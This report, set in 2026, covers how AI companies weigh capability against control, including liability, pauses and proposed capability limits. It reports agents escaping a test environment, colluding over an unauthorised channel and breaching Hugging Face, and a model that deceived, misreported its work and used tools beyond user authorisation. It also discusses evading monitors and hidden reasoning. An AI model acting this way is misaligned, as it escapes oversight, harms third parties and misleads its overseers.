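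Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement equalled about 4.5% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts at $33.2 billion. Copyright law sets damages for each copied work, so both sides could estimate what a trial might cost. There are no set damages for releasing a dangerous AI agent. A coalition of advocacy groups is now suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, and it will have to persuade a court to act before the harm occurs.

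In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been much worse. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, more than its developer could ever pay. The average loss is $1 billion. If the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident, a court could charge the developer an extra $10 billion when that accident happens. The developer would then expect to pay 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion, and would have a reason to fix the flaw. Weil also wants developers to pay for harm even when they were not careless, and to be required to carry insurance.

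The proposal would be hard to apply because a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts disagree about such chances by factors of a hundred or more. It may also conflict with the US Constitution, under which the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In this example they are a thousand times as large. The proposal also depends on small accidents coming first. If a system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, no court would ever have a case to decide.

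Even so, the proposal requires payment at a point where it could still change an owner's behaviour. The main alternative to relying on payment is to require approval in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that a regulator approve the most capable models before companies train or release them, much as the US aviation authority certifies new aircraft. It cites a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. Approval works only if regulators can recognise a dangerous model, a problem developers also face with their own tests.

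### Who else would bear the losses

AI systems can also harm companies that never bought them. Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July. A business in that position can sue, but first it has to discover the intrusion and work out whose agent was responsible.

Savers are exposed through pension and index funds. About 44% of the value of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, now depends on how well AI does, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). Bonds offer less protection than before because AI companies have issued about $466 billion of them this year. Rating agencies assess each borrower separately and do not allow for many defaulting at once. Savers who own a little of everything have good reason to want controllable AI, but they have almost no say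 at a company like Anthropic or Meta.

Workers cannot spread their risk in this way, because most people have one job. If a runaway system shut down a hospital's computers for a month, the hospital might claim on its insurance, but a cleaner paid by the hour would lose their wages. Users have often accepted terms of service that limit what they can recover, and many use AI because an employer or a government office requires it.

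Taxpayers would probably pay for much of the remaining damage. Governments tend to rescue banks and compensate victims when a disaster is too big for the courts. Since 1957, US law has capped what nuclear reactor operators must pay after an accident and left Congress to decide what to do about any damage above the cap. The cap helped persuade companies to build reactors. An AI company that expected similar help would have less reason to pay for control, even if nobody had promised it anything.

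Countries without AI companies are in the worst position. They collect little of the tax on AI profits, and they have no vote in the boardrooms or legislatures that decide how much risk to take. Jones's model implies that people on low incomes should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income would improve their lives more, but this holds only if the income reaches them. Someone in Malawi who gained nothing from AI would have no reason to accept any risk of dying from it. Malawi's government can decide which AI products to allow at home, but it cannot inspect a model in a Californian data centre or keep an escaped one out.

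## What companies have done when control and capability conflicted

AI companies have already had to choose between control and capability on a smaller scale, although the losses that worry insurers most have not happened yet. Their choices are better evidence of their preferences than their promises are. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two early decisions

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors and employees forced his return within five days. The episode is weak evidence that competition makes owners choose capability, although people often describe it as caution losing to commerce. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.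 The crisis is better evidence of the power investors and employees can have over a board, because a board that tried to stop a profitable but dangerous model might meet the same resistance.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a decision directly about control when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic stopping while its competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic repeated the argument in June, when it called for a pause that several companies would join and outsiders could verify. It conceded that a pause by one company would be easier, but said this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

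That is almost exactly the argument from competition, and Anthropic made it even though its founders could have outvoted any impatient shareholder. The decision left Anthropic free to keep training but damaged its reputation for caution. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The decision doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders cared more about revenue or safety, because someone who cared only about safety might also drop a promise that would leave less careful companies in front.

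In June, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within three months, however, it had slowed down on its own.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,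 companies say*.

The break-in supports the view that owners can lose control of their systems without realising it, but it is not itself evidence of what they prefer, because nobody at OpenAI chose this outcome. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it occurred, according to Fortune (2026). The company had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The loss of control was temporary and did little economic damage. OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released.

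OpenAI then had to decide how much research to give up while it improved its safeguards. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed this work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it described these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones.

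On 7 August OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing work on a model specifically because of fears about hacking.

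The pause delayed OpenAI's research and required extra engineering, and its new monitors use additional computing power, but OpenAI did not give up the model. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since mentioned a September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. This may have been a second pause or a continuation of the first.

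These decisions fit the self-interest argument fairly well. The failure was visible, the company survived it, and OpenAI could expect another one to damage trust in the company and perhaps lead to lawsuits. The decisions also count against the strongest version of the competition argument, because OpenAI paused even though its main rival did not. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Competition may still have kept the pause short.

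OpenAI acted partly out of fear of cyberattacks, which is not always a fear about controlling AI. It distinguished between people using Astra for attacks and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. A company would want to encrypt a model's weights against thieves even if the model obeyed every instruction. But a company worried only about criminals would have had less reason to pause training on models that no outsider could use, so the pause is better evidence of a desire for control than the security measures are.

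### Why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The company had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, for example by using outside tools and services.

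Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not quite met the bar and that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Her remark implies that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at some things, but it doesn't show how much better.

This is the closest real equivalent to the choice between the two office models. OpenAI kept selling the model that stayed within its instructions more reliably, even though Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier and a company that always put capability first would have been eager to respond. The decision is the best evidence in these cases for the self-interest argument. A customer who gives an agent a long task and gets a false account of the work has to check all of it, so the agent saves much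 less time than it appears to.

OpenAI probably lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra's release than it would have by discarding the whole model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company decided to keep the underlying base model for later versions, find out what had gone wrong and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. The base model is the most expensive part to produce. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned.

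It is hard to tell whether the extra work made the next model less useful. Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he wrote in *AI #197* (thezvi) that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's impression, and OpenAI's attempt to make the model more honest is only one possible cause of any decline.

OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful that month. The previous week, it had told The New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system, and the company had found more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent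 oversight. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) noted that members of Congress were working on a bill for an AI "kill switch".

Legal exposure is consistent with the self-interest argument, because lawsuits and investigations are among the things that make owners face consequences for harming others. But OpenAI might have accepted more deception in a model it had finished when it faced less scrutiny. If so, its caution depended on recent, embarrassing failures and would weaken as people forgot them.

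### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

By then the leaders of several competing companies were publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Over 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Dario Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop on its own.

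On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, a more cautious position than Anthropic had taken in August.

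Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He compared studying them for this purpose to learning psychology from bacteria. Current models are capable enough to study, so he thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it says.
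2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators make it easier for rivals to believe a company's promises, which matters a great deal in the models of racing companies described earlier, and their presence alone does not slow the company down. The second and third steps would reduce capability much more, and Anthropic could not take them alone.

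Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect customers from bad products, but it would leave the companies with private systems better than anyone else's, which is one of the routes to a coup described earlier.

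The argument from competition predicts this support for an industry-wide rule, and a company gives up nothing by endorsing such a rule until it takes effect. It is also easier for companies in the lead to favour slowing down. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the most advanced work and that China seems far behind, so the proposal need not endanger that lead.

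President Trump rejected the idea. He wrote on 14 September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel. He also said that whoever wins AI wins. His response fits part of the argument about power. Acemoglu and Robinson expect rulers who face a foreign threat to hold back technology less, and Trump wanted both to beat other countries and to be in control himself. But he later met Amodei, and at the end of September the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

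The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from decisions about AI's rules. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs without permission. A country in second place has little reason to accept a slowdown meant to keep it there. American supporters can reply that nobody would slow down if the main effect were to let a rival government overtake them. The third step is the hardest because each side fears the other.

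### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The second step raises a legal problem. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or share out customers, as illegal per se. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

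An agreement to share the results of a safety test would probably come under the rule of reason, because each company could still sell whatever it liked. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier. Suppose two companies are about to release models that do a $10 job for $5. If they agree to wait six months, a customer who needs 1,000 such jobs a month pays an extra $30,000 over that period. A cartel that restricted output would have the same effect, although these companies might have much better motives.

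Good motives do not fully protect companies that agree to restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said the society could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, though they might try to show that the agreement made their products better.

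*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it would clearly benefit the public. After Anthropic called for a coordinated pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent one. Felstead's proposals include new legislation and safe harbours, rules that protect companies from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. An article in Lawfare suggests that, even without a new law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

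Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. But antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying its own model without an agreement with its rivals, or stop companies from lobbying together for a law that would bind them all. Executives who say they would slow down if the law allowed it are asking for permission to act jointly. Companies rarely slow down alone because they fear falling behind.

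### What Anthropic told investors about closing the loop

Six weeks after Amodei warned about AI building its own successors, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that AI-assisted AI development, which it calls "closing the loop", was central to its business. Faster development helps Anthropic sell more capable products and keep its lead, but it could leave the company with less understanding of the models it sells, which was one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down.

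METR studied Anthropic's speed from 12 August to 29 October and found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate covers well-specified tasks and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

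METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that progress could accelerate further by default. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the increase would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking the result.

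Anthropic kept releasing new models while Amodei called for restraint. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean stopping technical progress, so the releases did not break a promise, but they do suggest that competition still set much of the company's timetable.

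The growth in Claude's share of the research is the best example here of the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. No single decision gave Claude authority over its successors, and each increase in its role presumably made the researchers more productive. Anthropic's managers still have the right to stop, but if Claude's share keeps growing, they will depend increasingly on Claude's advice in deciding whether to do so.

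### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

Anthropic slowed down somewhat at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

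Anthropic's largest step was to postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its next model before starting, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capability moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were still moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continued and will recover some of the lost time. The delay will last longer if Amodei is not satisfied with the security work by January.

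Anthropic also decided that when a new model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety work during that time. The wait probably delays research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes them 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of research by waiting two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, which by the same calculation would set them back six to nine days. The loss would be much greater if each new model doubled the speed of research.

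*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, is the source of several details about these measures and is scathing about them. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. These are good reasons to want evaluators to check the delay, but weaker reasons to think that Anthropic invented it, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to legal penalties. The post accepts that something in the schedule probably moved.

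Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public. However, its concern was mostly misuse, and Amodei had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

Together, these decisions are modest evidence against the view that competitive pressure always overrides caution. Anthropic had argued in February and June that stopping alone would only help its rivals, yet it delayed its next model without any agreement with them. The race models could reconcile the two positions. In those models, a leader can be careful without falling behind as long as the delay is shorter than its lead, and Anthropic delayed by six weeks with a lead of several months. The test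 will come if Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January and a competitor has almost caught up.

### Share sales and smaller rivals

Cynics say companies talk about danger because it helps sell shares. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing three days before its June essay on self-improving AI. The second pacing essay came out eleven days after trading began, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. The blog's author admits that an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy, and that there is no proof anyone planned the timing.

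Coincidences like these are weak evidence, because in 2026 Anthropic released models, raised money or published warnings so often that almost any statement would have fallen close to a commercial event. Amodei had also worried about AI risk for years before he had shares to sell to the public. The desire to impress investors could explain an essay or a vague promise, but it is a worse explanation for moving over 100 people off capability work or cancelling a model a few weeks before its launch. Anthropic's filing even listed safety work as a commercial risk.

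Protection from smaller rivals is harder to dismiss as a motive, because people who believe in the danger could also want it. Suppose tests, audits and evaluators cost a company $200 million a year. That is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $1 billion. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares safety rules for AI to approval procedures so expensive that they would keep generic drugs off the market.

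The law that Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to comply until they tried to catch up, which is also when they would threaten Anthropic most. Whether such a barrier would harm the public depends on how much safety work slows a company down. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, when safety gets much harder as capability grows, helping a laggard catch up makes every company less careful, so a rule that protects the leaders' profits can also lower the risk.

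Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some support. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Soon after the draft became public, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the language on state law. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum and allow states to go further. Either he had changed the company's position, or the company had asked legislators for less regulation than he supported in public.

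### A limit on capability and how to measure it

OpenAI has proposed the most direct way to trade capability for control, a limit on how capable AI may become. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on a common ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains how he would measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2.5 means, roughly, that the model gives the correct token a 40% chance on average.

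OpenAI uses loss, the logarithm of perplexity. On a sample of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8, a level Pachocki associates with their breakthroughs in mathematics and hacking. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model would assign the correct token a probability of about 50%, but he does not know what they would be. He did not propose those figures as the ceiling.

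Altman and Brockman turned this into a broader principle on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before exceeding each limit, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

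Taken literally, that last sentence contradicts the view that owners will choose capability. But OpenAI has not had to give anything up for it so far, because the proposal contains no number, date or enforcement body. The passage about competitors is more revealing, because in it Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and said that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. They want control but doubt that they can maintain much of it alone. OpenAI did give something up by publishing its loss figures, which show rivals how far it has got.

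Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the loss of Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that limiting loss would not work, because developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model far more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index in the table combines many benchmarks, and higher scores are better.

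| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140. Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A shared limit would need a shared test, which companies would then have a reason to game.

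Kaplan's more serious objection is that the limit could make control worse. If companies could not improve their base models, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, and flaws in its rewards would matter more. Larger models also showed less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledged that models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this result harder to interpret.

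Part of this criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI's proposal, because Pachocki, Altman and Brockman all wanted to use perplexity alongside other measures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) raised both main technical objections before Kaplan did and still judged the measure highly useful. Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing, since companies keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold above which California's law treats a model as a frontier model.

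Kaplan would have companies measure finished models' abilities, test directly whether the models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and admit outside auditors. They would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Anthropic already does some version of most of these things, so it would have to change less than many competitors.

The two companies largely agree about the danger that led OpenAI to propose a limit. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and he reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. He expects that companies can still detect particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if they make their monitoring models more capable as the models they watch improve. Pachocki would hold capability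 back until there is a better way to monitor models than reading their reasoning. Neither company has yet agreed to a ceiling that would stop it from training its next model.
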